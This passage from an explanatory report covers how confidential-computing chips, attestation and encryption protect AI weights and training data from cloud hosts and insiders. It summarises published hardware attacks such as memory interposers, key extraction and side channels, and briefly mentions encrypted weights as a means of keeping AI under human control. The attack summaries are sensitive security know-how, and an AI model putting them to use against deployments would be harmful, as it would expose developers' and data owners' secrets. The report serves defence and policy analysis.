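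The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, covers weights that have left the developer's servers. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the developer signs a list of conditions that the receiving machines must meet. When a protected program starts, it requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns a hardware report tied to that challenge, so nobody can reuse an old report. The broker checks the signatures and whether any certificate has been revoked, then releases a key that only that program can use. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

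OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration proves less because it runs the broker and the program together on an ordinary computer with artificial evidence. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic checks on AI chips. Help Net Security also notes that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip.

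For SL4, RAND wants the key to exist only inside the TEE, whereas in the manifest's design a broker outside the TEE releases it. Using a broker makes it easier to move a model between hosts, but anyone who takes over the broker could unlock the weights. Both designs concern finished models, and a training version would also have to cover every checkpoint the run creates.

### Theft through the developer's own staff

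Hiding the weights from the host does not protect them from the developer's own staff, and a thief may find it easier to bribe an engineer than to read a host's memory. RAND warns that extra protection against one type of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere. Even its SL3 measures, which are meant to stop insiders, let up to 50 people access the weights directly on an isolated network and up to 20 people copy them.

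Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep out the developer's own staff too. If several people must approve the code that runs inside it, no single engineer could copy the weights. This works fairly well for serving, where the code can stay simple and rarely change. It works less well for training, because engineers modify the code often, and every change gives someone a chance to add a leak that the reviewers miss.

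The reply is even weaker for methods. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence threats, such as recruiting an insider, highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. An engineer can describe a new training technique in conversation, and no chip can prevent that. Confidential training can stop a host from reading the code, but it leaves many other routes to the methods open.

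### A host can still switch off the machines

A host can still shut down its machines when the weights are encrypted. SpaceX asked for a short initial lease so that it could take back the capacity if its own needs grew, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX's Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors reports that, under the terms in Anthropic's October filing, either side can give 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers.

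Developers can reduce this risk by using several hosts and negotiating longer notice. Sealing the weights prevents a host that ends the contract from reading the checkpoints it still holds. But strict sealing can make a sudden cut-off worse. If the key exists only inside the host's hardware, as RAND's SL4 requires, the developer could lose its checkpoints along with the machines. To avoid this, it would need to have the key passed to a second attested environment, preferably at another host, before any dispute began.

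### Secrecy from outside inspectors

Protection that stops a host from reading the weights could also stop a regulator. A developer might cite the risk of theft to refuse an inspection, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

Strong security can also make inspection easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring the use of a model means monitoring every running copy. If the weights stay in a few known data centres, inspectors know where to look, whereas a stolen copy could run anywhere. But the paper requires that another party be able to verify the security, including its protection against insiders, rather than take the developer's word for it.

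Attestation can supply part of the evidence, because a chip can send its report to a regulator as well as to the developer. But a regulator that wants to know how much computing or which data went into a model also needs evidence from the training run itself.

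## How a secure chip hides a training run from its host

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model on rented computers with secure chips. The protection has to cover the whole job, from the upload of the patient records to the return of the finished weights, because one readable copy at any stage would expose the records or the weights to the host.

### Measured boot

The training job runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that no software can read. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the host's hypervisor still manages this memory but can read only encrypted data there. But it can detect which parts of the memory the program uses.

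Several programs run before the training software does. Firmware starts a bootloader, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), which then starts the applications. A tampered version of any of these could leak the records. In a measured boot, the machine hashes each program before running it and adds the hash to a protected register. The usual rule is

*R*ₙₑₓₜ = H(*R* ‖ H(program)),

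where *R* is the register's current value, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a changed, missing or reordered program produces a different final value. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice.

The GPU, the AI chip that does most of the calculation, starts in its own confidential mode. A small protected circuit on the chip measures the GPU's firmware.

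### The signed reports and the owner's check

The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report. The processor's report contains the boot measurements, the firmware versions and a random number that the hospital has just chosen, so the host cannot reuse an old report. The processor signs it with an attestation key that the chip maker has certified. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the GPU during manufacture and says that the host and its software never have access to it.

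The hospital needs to know that the two reports belong together. Otherwise a host could pair a genuine confidential machine with a GPU whose protection is switched off. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models and customers' software inside TEEs, links the reports at boot. According to Gloria Z, the first program in its virtual machine collects the GPU's report and adds the result to the report that the processor signs.

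The hospital then checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, the random number is correct, the firmware has no known flaws, and the measurements match the software it approved. NVIDIA runs a service that compares the combined evidence with a list of known good values. For the training software, the hospital or an independent examiner has to supply the expected value by building the program from its source code and hashing the result. This works only if everyone who builds the program gets an identical file, which requires using the same version of every tool and library.

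A correct measurement can still leave out something important. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it stressed the danger of unmeasured settings, such as start-up options. In a training job, an unmeasured setting might control where the program saves its checkpoints, which would let the host make an approved program write readable weights to the host's own disk. To close this kind of gap, Tinfoil's design ties the configuration file to the measured start-up command. The measurement also covers the software only at launch, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running kernel could alter programs without changing the measurement.

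### Releasing the key

In NVIDIA's reference design, as in the Weight Custody Manifest, an outside key broker releases the decryption key. The hospital could run the broker itself, so the host would never handle the key.

Gloria Z warns that if the software accepts data before the check is complete, secrets will sit for a time in a machine that nobody outside has verified. The training program should therefore start with only encrypted records, which it cannot use until the key arrives.

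Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow the training steps. If a fault forces the job to restart on another machine, the hospital's broker has to repeat the check before releasing the key again. A run that lasts for weeks may need many of these repeat checks.

### Training and export

The training program uses the key to decrypt a batch of records in the virtual machine's protected memory. The GPU cannot fetch data directly from this encrypted memory, as it normally would from main memory, so the program encrypts the batch again with a key it shares with the GPU and copies it into a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU collects the encrypted batch from the buffer and decrypts it internally. Results return by the same route, and the processor's commands to the GPU are also encrypted.

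The data is readable inside the GPU, so the chip multiplies and adds as usual. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026), who work at Tinfoil, found essentially no slowdown in the calculation itself. The delays arise when data or commands cross between chips.

To save a checkpoint, the GPU sends the weights and optimiser state back to the virtual machine, where the training software must encrypt them before writing them to the host's disk. The TEE does not do this automatically, and NVIDIA states that its design leaves storage and network connections to the application. At the end of the job, the program encrypts the fine-tuned weights with a key the hospital holds, then sends them out. The host is left with encrypted files and whatever it could learn from the job's timing and the amount of data moved.

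### Where the data is readable

The table follows the data through three generations of NVIDIA hardware. The Rubin column rests on the company's descriptions.

| Place | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor registers | Readable inside the chip | Readable inside the chip | Inside the TEE |
| Main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the TEE |
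| GPU memory | Readable inside the GPU package | Readable inside the GPU package | Inside the TEE |
| Processor-to-GPU link | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU-to-GPU links | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted, for 72 GPUs |
| Links between machines | Left to software | Left to software | Left to software beyond the rack |

Verma and Drean state that GPU memory holds unencrypted data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the memory as encrypted in its introduction but leaves it out of its detailed list of encrypted boundaries. The memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU's cores, and the design relies on that package to keep attackers out.

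The links between GPUs changed most from Hopper to Blackwell. Hopper isolates a customer's GPUs as a group from the rest of the machine but does not encrypt the traffic between them. The host's software cannot reach that traffic, but someone who tapped the connections could read it. Blackwell encrypts the connections and no longer requires trust in the NVSwitch, the chip that routes data between GPUs. On Hopper, the NVSwitch handles that data in readable form.

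Encrypting gradients so that the switch can't read them improves security but slows training somewhat. In ordinary training, the switch can add up gradients as they pass through it, which saves the GPUs work. A switch outside the trusted area can't read the encrypted gradients to add them, so the GPUs have to exchange them and do the sums themselves.

### What Rubin adds

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area from a server to a rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes NVIDIA calling the system the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" and saying it protects training data, among other things.

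Part of the advance comes from the CPU. NVIDIA's comparison of its CPUs lists confidential computing as supported on Vera, which accompanies the Rubin GPUs, but not on its predecessor, Grace. NVIDIA's earlier 72-GPU Blackwell racks used Grace, so confidential training on Blackwell has meant using smaller servers with Intel or AMD CPUs.

Rubin racks are running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, and the first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). This shows that customers can get the hardware, but not whether they can rent a whole rack with confidential mode switched on, or how fast a training run would be in that mode. The measurements that follow all come from Hopper and Blackwell.

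### How much slower training becomes

Workshop Labs and Tinfoil measured the slowdown for a job like the hospital's using Silo, Workshop Labs' private fine-tuning system. They timed five short runs on the same hardware, with confidential mode on and off, and extrapolated to a full job. They estimated that confidential mode adds 11 minutes to a two-hour run, or about 9%. The comparison isolates the effect of the mode well, but the extrapolation assumes that a full job runs at the same pace as the short ones. Both companies also have a commercial interest in a low figure.

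Tinfoil's other tests found larger slowdowns. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two open models on eight-GPU servers, with one run in each mode, and compared typical speeds after they had stabilized. They report the loss in throughput (work done per second), while *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports the time per step. The table converts both to extra time. For example, a job that loses 18% of its throughput takes 1/0.82 times as long, or 22% longer.

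| Test | GPUs | Job | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | 8 B200 | 41B model, 16-bit | 13% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | 8 B200 | 41B model, 8-bit | 24% |
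| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | 8 B200 | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 11% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. It slows down more because each step involves less calculation but needs almost as many commands and transfers. The 8-bit run follows the same pattern because lower-precision numbers are meant to shorten the calculation, which makes communication a larger share of the step. A customer who picks the fine-tuning method that needs the least computation may therefore see the largest percentage slowdown from confidentiality.

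Some of the delay comes from sending commands to the GPU. A training step can involve hundreds or thousands of commands, each of which starts a piece of work. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode on the B300 raised the time for each command from 7.4 to 26 millionths of a second. Software can avoid much of this delay by recording a fixed sequence of commands and replaying it with a single command.

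*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* attributes the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But Verma and Drean measured almost the same delay per exchange on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt that traffic (9 to 13 microseconds, compared with 10 to 15 on Blackwell). They conclude that most of the delay is a fixed set-up time in NVIDIA's firmware. Their comparison is good evidence that encryption is not the only cause. If they are right about the firmware, engineers can reduce the slowdown by sending fewer, larger messages.

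An academic study by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found far larger slowdowns. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. Training the language model GPT-2-XL took 41.6 times as long, which fell to about three times after they combined the gradients into larger messages.

Their explanation starts with how GPUs combine gradients. In the common "ring" method, each GPU passes a piece of its gradients to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes the sum on. The finished sums then travel round the ring again. With *n* GPUs, this takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds, and in each round a GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another. If the software splits the gradients into *k* batches, each GPU performs

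4*k*(*n* − 1)

cryptographic operations per training step, counting encryption and decryption at both stages as Lee and colleagues do. For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, *k* was 142, which gives 1,704 operations. Without protection, the exchange had taken at most 2.6% of the step.

The count explains why larger messages help, but the slowdowns are probably much too high for current hardware. NVIDIA had not released the drivers needed to use several protected GPUs together, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU encryption software. They checked it against a real H100, but only one, so they could not test traffic between GPUs. They also ran GPT-2-XL with one training example per GPU, which meant there was little computation relative to communication. On real Blackwell chips, encryption reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by only about 10% to 18%.

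The limits on debugging inside a TEE also make slow runs harder to diagnose. The GPU's ordinary timers become unreliable because precise timings could leak secrets, so engineers must rely on measurements from the CPU and on the total time a step takes.

### NVIDIA's figures for running models

NVIDIA advertises that confidential mode runs at up to 98% of normal speed, but that figure is for inference. In its tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. These are a vendor's results, obtained with software adjusted for confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found a similar loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software, and a loss of 34% to 39% on one GPU with a standard version of the software.

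Inference avoids the overheads that matter most in training, because the weights stay on the GPUs and little data moves between processor and GPU for each word of the answer. It loses this advantage when the weights have to move. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by repeatedly swapping models in and out of a single H100. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so confidential mode reduced it by roughly a third. Training does not swap models, but the GPUs exchange gradients at every step, so an inference figure is of little use for estimating how much confidential mode slows training.

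### Why links between machines matter most for pretraining

All of the training tests in the table used a single server. The commercial products also use a single server. Tinfoil (2026), for example, offers protected containers for training with up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs. Pretraining a leading model takes thousands of GPUs, so much of its traffic has to travel between servers.

A host that could read the traffic between machines would not need to break into the chips. Lee and colleagues describe a common method, fully sharded training, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the other parts when it needs them. The weights then cross the links between machines at every step. In simpler arrangements the gradients cross instead, and they can reveal training text. The developer therefore has to encrypt these links to hide the model from the host.

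Encrypting traffic between GPUs on different machines is slow on current hardware because the data has to take a longer route. In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads directly from GPU memory, but Blackwell's confidential mode blocks this. The data instead travels from the GPU through the bounce buffer to the processor, across the network to another processor, and through a second bounce buffer to the other GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between processor and GPU, compared with about 50 without protection. Adding processor threads doesn't help, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core.

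These tests did not cover training across machines, but the time it would add can be roughly estimated. The 16-bit gradients of the 41-billion-parameter model take up 82 gigabytes, or about 10 gigabytes for each of a server's eight GPUs. To combine them with those of many other servers in a ring, each GPU has to send about 20 gigabytes and receive as much. At 10 gigabytes per second, that takes about four seconds if sending and receiving cannot overlap. A full step on one server took 15.8 seconds, so the cross-machine traffic could add about a quarter to the time, on top of the 13% already measured. Larger batches would reduce that share, and more precise gradients or fully sharded training would raise it.

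A standard called TDISP could restore the shortcut by letting a GPU and a network card join the protected area directly, with hardware encrypting the data between them. But it needs support from the processor, both devices, their drivers and the operating system, and as of June 2026 it was not available on the Intel and Blackwell servers tested. Lee and colleagues associate TDISP with version 6 of PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. NVIDIA's Vera processor supports that version, which makes TDISP possible on Rubin but does not show that it works there.

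Rubin also helps by keeping more of the traffic inside a protected rack. Even so, a full Rubin installation, which NVIDIA calls a POD, contains 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks, and a cluster with as many processors as SpaceX's Colossus 1 would need more than 3,000 racks. Each rack would have to check the others' attestation before sending them weights or gradients, and repeat the check whenever a failed machine was replaced. A single rack running altered software could pass the weights to the host.

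The 9% slowdown measured for Silo includes none of this. It shows that a hospital can fine-tune a model confidentially without losing much time. A developer that wants to pretrain on a rival's cluster must either send its traffic over the slow encrypted path, which delays training by an amount nobody has yet published, or leave the links readable and rely on guards and locked rooms to keep the host away from them.

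## Whom the parties must still trust

Confidential hardware removes the host's software from the trusted computing base, but the parties must still trust the chip maker, the people who write, build and audit the remaining software, and anyone who can open the server. In a rented data centre, the host usually controls the guards and locked rooms, so a developer that relies on them is still trusting the party that secure chips were meant to keep out.

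The data owner needs all of these parties to be reliable. If a hospital is 95% confident in each of five parties and their failures are independent, its confidence that none of them will fail is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The hospital may still be better off trusting these parties than trusting the host, because a chip maker or an auditor has less opportunity to read one customer's records and less to gain from it.

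### The chip maker's keys

An attestation report is convincing only because the chip maker has certified the key that signed it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds such a key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports without having the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA could therefore vouch for a machine that protects nothing, and so could a thief or a government that obtained their keys. Meta accepts this risk in the system that runs WhatsApp's AI features inside AMD and NVIDIA TEEs. Meta's white paper on the system, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), lists malicious staff at suppliers as a threat but treats collusion with the hardware vendors as out of scope.

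Keys can also escape from the chip itself. AMD tries to limit the damage by giving each firmware version its own signing key. Every processor contains a secret root seed, *s*₂₅₅, and computes a chain of further seeds from it:

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵥ),

where H is a hash function and *v* is the firmware's security version. The firmware receives only values derived from the seed for its own version. Nobody can run H backwards, so an attacker who takes over outdated firmware cannot compute the key of a newer, repaired version.

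In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root seed from Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. They used a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited a missing protection around the stored seed. The seed let them forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released. The attack requires control of the server's software and firmware, which a host has.

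AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack starts from the flaw it had already disclosed. The problem remains for data owners, since AMD's remedy for that flaw relied on the chain of seeds, and anyone with the root seed can compute every key in it. The faulty start-up code is also permanently built into the chip. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan and found that later generations check their firmware in a way that blocks the first step. A cautious owner can therefore refuse reports from Milan processors.

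### Anyone who can open the server

Researchers published three attacks on encrypted memory in 2025, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and the motherboard. The memory holds only encrypted data, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current server chips encrypt it deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker can learn secrets by matching repeated patterns, or can make the processor read from the wrong place.

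The equipment is cheap. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, gives the cost of the first two set-ups. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, although earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | What the researchers undid |
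|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Secrecy of Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Secrecy and integrity of Intel SGX memory; attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (newer servers) | Attestation for Intel SGX and TDX; secrecy of keys inside an AMD virtual machine; NVIDIA's GPU check |

TEE.fail has the widest consequences for training. Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for software running on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running the work without any protection, by presenting a GPU report from a different machine as their own. A fraudster who had compromised one server elsewhere could trick a hospital's key broker into releasing the key to the patient records, without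 breaking into the data centre where the hospital believes its job is running.

The attacker needs only brief physical access to a machine. SecurityWeek reports that the likely users of the Battering RAM attack include rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, police, and suppliers who tamper with memory modules before delivery.

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside what their products promise to stop. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity mode, available on its newer processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position for the TEE.fail attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company planned no fix for Battering RAM, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*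 (2025) says the same about TEE.fail.

AMD has made an exception for a flaw that firmware could repair. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a separate weakness that also requires physical access. Memory encryption is harder to change because it is built into the silicon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no update to existing processors can fix it. Sakurai does not expect a robust hardware fix in 2026.

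Intel's earlier design for personal computers resisted these attacks but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, less than training needs. To protect up to a terabyte in its server design, Intel gave up some of that resistance.

Meta relies on the sealed package and the speed of the connections to deter anyone from tapping the unencrypted memory inside the GPU. For the unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs, it also cites the lack of commercial equipment that could read them. The absence of such equipment is a weak long-term defence, because the estimated cost of tapping ordinary memory has fallen so far.

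Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, yet many customers choose them so that they do not have to trust the operator. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) attributes this reliance partly to exaggerated promises by companies that use the chips. RAND's security level SL4 requires a TEE that resists physical attack, and these results show that current server processors do not meet that condition.

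### What the host can infer without opening anything

A host can often exploit side channels with software alone. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that runs on the host and traces which parts of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine uses, down to the blocks that the processor fetches at once. Multiplying large matrices usually touches the same memory whatever the numbers are, so it reveals little. Splitting text into tokens can reveal more, because the program looks up fragments of the text in a table, and which parts of the table it reads depends on the text.

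TEE flaws can also expose model weights. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of these flaws lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing changes in encrypted memory.

AMD considers the techniques in TDXRay already known and out of scope for its own chips. It advises programmers to use constant-time algorithms, whose timing and memory use do not depend on the secret data. Developers of training software must therefore prevent a leak that the hardware allows. Gloria Z notes a further difficulty for regulators, since a processor's performance counters could help a verifier check how much computing a run used, but researchers have shown that these counters can also leak secrets.

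### The people who write, build and check the software

WhatsApp's system is the best-documented case of software with gaps in its signed measurement, because Meta commissioned two outside audits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues found in twelve weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. The security company NCC Group listed another 21, according to Heise's *Writing Help*.

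Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that one of the serious flaws concerned settings that the system loaded after taking its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used these settings to load code that copied users' messages, and the attestation report would still have looked valid. The measurement also omitted the list of hardware devices that the host gives the virtual machine at start-up, so a host could have invented a device and given it access to protected memory.

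Another flaw was that WhatsApp's software accepted the version the firmware reported instead of checking the version in AMD's signed certificate, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. On a Milan processor whose root seed had leaked, checking the certificate would not have helped, because an attacker with the seed could sign as any version.

Before launch, Meta completely fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems lay in the implementation and not in the idea of a TEE, but expected other deployments to repeat them. Training systems are likely to do so, since they have more settings than WhatsApp's service and their engineers change the code often.

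Frequent changes also limit how much assurance an audit can provide. Meta releases a new version of the base system every week, so a dozen versions could appear during a twelve-week audit. A customer therefore has to trust Meta's internal reviews between audits or pay to have every change examined.

The parties must also trust the builder, who turns source code into the program that runs. If outsiders cannot build an identical program from the same source, they cannot rule out that someone added a backdoor during the build. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult. Gloria Z describes a common alternative: a service such as GitHub Actions builds the program and signs a statement of what it did. The customer must then trust that service as well.

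Meta gives finished programs to eligible researchers, who can inspect them and run them in conditions close to the real service's. It keeps its models and system prompts private. A developer with secret training code would have to withhold more, and its customers would have to rely on whichever auditors it gave access.

### A commercial host and a state

A commercial host has the physical access these attacks require, but its management would risk large contracts by using that access, as SpaceX would risk its business with Anthropic. The host also has little influence over the chip makers, which sell to its competitors too. The more likely attackers are a bribed technician and an intruder on the host's network. Confidential hardware stops the intruder unless the software has a flaw, and it forces the technician to tamper with a machine in a guarded building instead of copying files from a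 desk.

A state has fewer reasons not to tamper with the machines, since its own police will not investigate, and it can take its time. Gloria Z lists the advantages a state has in a dispute over an AI treaty: access to the data centres before any inspection, leverage over chip makers, and large intelligence services. The table assumes that the owner of the data or weights sends them to the host's machines.

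| Guarantee | Commercial host with a reputation to lose | State that holds the machines and may influence the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| The host cannot read the job's memory | Survives against software attacks if everything is up to date, but not against a technician with an interposer | Fails once the state's technicians tamper with the server |
| Attestation identifies the software | Survives if the owner also knows who controls the machine | Fails, because the state can extract a key or obtain a false certificate |
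| Stored files stay secret if their key never enters the host's machines | Survives | Survives |

The last guarantee is useful for backups but not during training, because the job needs the key. A commercial host can also move from one column to the other if a government orders it to cooperate.

When a state trains its own model under an agreement and other states want to check what it did, physical attacks undermine the proof of what was run. A state that can extract a signing key can attest to a small, permitted run while the machines do something else. These attacks do not threaten the run's secrecy, because the state already controls the machines and the secrets on them.

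The other states may distrust the chip maker as much as the host. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so China would have to believe that Washington had never obtained a key from any of them. Gloria Z thinks a treaty that depends only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), likewise lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification built into AI chips.

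### Proving who controls the machine

The remedies closest to everyday use let the customer check whose building a machine is in. In Sakurai's design, the machine's owner signs a certificate that contains the processor's unique identifier. The customer checks the ordinary attestation report, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. A forger who has extracted a key from another server fails this check, because the chip maker has tied the stolen key to that server's identifier. In tests of a prototype on Intel hardware, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

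Similar tools already exist. Intel supplies one for its own processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies sign reports with a company-specific key. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly evidence, which can include a visit by members or radio tags that reveal tampering.

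These tools stop a stranger with a second-hand server from posing as Google, but they cannot stop Google from tampering with its own servers. Sakurai explicitly assumes that the organisation keeps its machines secure. A hospital that trusts its cloud company's data centres gains a lot from these tools, but a developer training on a rival's cluster gains much less, since it already knows who controls the machines.

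### Enclosures, inspections and logs

Tamper-evident enclosures would directly address the risk that a rival tampers with the servers in its own cluster, because opening a server would leave a mark or erase its keys. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems researchers still have to solve. They also propose small computing clusters that rival parties would secure together. The Alliance's visits are a modest working example of joint inspection, but joint control of AI data centres remains a proposal for agreements between states.

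Meta already submits the hash of each new program to a public log kept by the internet company Cloudflare, and a user's phone will not connect to software missing from that log. This makes it hard for Meta to give one person a secretly altered version. Meta also logs the identities of the processors it has authorised. NCC Group (2025) counts Cloudflare among the outside companies with key roles in Meta's service, and users must trust it to keep the log honestly. The log does not use a Merkle tree, which would let outsiders check that nobody had removed or changed an entry.

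A developer could log the hashes of its training programs without publishing the code. Outsiders would then know if a program changed, but only an auditor with access to the code could tell them what the change did.

### More keys and open chips

Spreading trust over several signing keys is still mostly an idea. Gloria Z suggests involving more parties so that no single company could certify a false machine. A customer already receives signatures from two companies when an Intel or AMD processor works with an NVIDIA GPU. But each signature covers a different chip, and TEE.fail defeated the combination by forging the processor's report and borrowing a genuine one for the GPU. A second key would add real protection only if it were used to sign the same facts as the first and the same attack could not compromise both.

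Another proposal is to use a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny random differences in its manufacture. The chip maker would then have no secret key to install or lose, but someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips.

Open chip designs exist for small security components. Gloria Z cites OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as examples, and says some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. For leading AI chips, Baker and colleagues say that well-vetted open security designs still need to be created and adopted. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. Without one, a buyer could read the design but would not know whether the factory had followed it.

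Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance is that hardware is hard to audit, and that openness is the way to overcome it. The memory attacks suggest that openness is not enough. Intel published the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, four years before researchers exploited them with cheap equipment. A state that reads about such limits can decide not to rely on the chip, but removing the weakness requires a new encryption design that can protect a terabyte of memory without slowing the machine too much.

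## Training on encrypted or split data without secure chips

A hospital that does not want to depend on a chip maker's keys or a data centre's guards can protect its records with cryptography. With homomorphic encryption, a host trains on encrypted records that only the hospital can decrypt. With secure multi-party computation, the hospital splits its records into pieces that reveal nothing individually, and two or more hosts train on them together. Researchers have fine-tuned small models with each method, but far more slowly than on secure chips.

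### One training step on encrypted numbers

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and predicts *y* as *wx*. If the loss is ½(*wx* − *y*)², the gradient is (*wx* − *y*)*x*, and one training step gives

*w*ₙₑₓₜ = *w* − η(*wx* − *y*)*x*,

where η sets the size of the step. Take *w* = 3, η = 0.1 and a record with *x* = 2 and *y* = 7. The hospital encrypts the record as Enc(2) and Enc(7) and sends it to the host, which works through the formula:

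1. It multiplies Enc(2) by 3 and gets Enc(6), the prediction.
2. It subtracts Enc(7) and gets Enc(−1), the error.
3. It multiplies Enc(−1) by Enc(2) and gets Enc(−2), the gradient.
4. It multiplies the gradient by 0.1 and subtracts the result from 3, which gives Enc(3.2).

With the new weight, the model predicts 6.4, which is closer to 7. The host calculated this weight from encrypted data, so it cannot read the result, and the model is encrypted too from the second step onwards. Only the hospital can decrypt the finished model.

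Andrew Trask, who later founded OpenMined, saw early on that keeping a model's weights encrypted gives the key holder control over the model. His 2017 tutorial on encrypted deep learning trained a small network with encrypted weights on unencrypted text. He wanted to stop thieves from using a valuable network and to keep a very capable AI under human control, since the key holder could decrypt single predictions without ever releasing the model itself. The idea has had little practical effect on large models because it requires too much computation.

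### Noise, refreshing and polynomials

Much of that cost comes from the random errors that make the encryption secure. In a simplified version of the usual scheme, the ciphertext (the encrypted form) of a number *m* is a pair (*a*, *b*) with

*b* = *a* · *s* + Δ*m* + *e* (mod *q*),

where *s* is the secret key, *a* is random, Δ is a large scaling factor and *e* is a small random error. The key holder subtracts *a* · *s* and divides by Δ, which leaves *m* and a negligible error. Without *e*, anyone who knew a few of the encrypted numbers could find *s* with school algebra.

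Adding two ciphertexts adds their errors, which does little harm. Multiplying them gives

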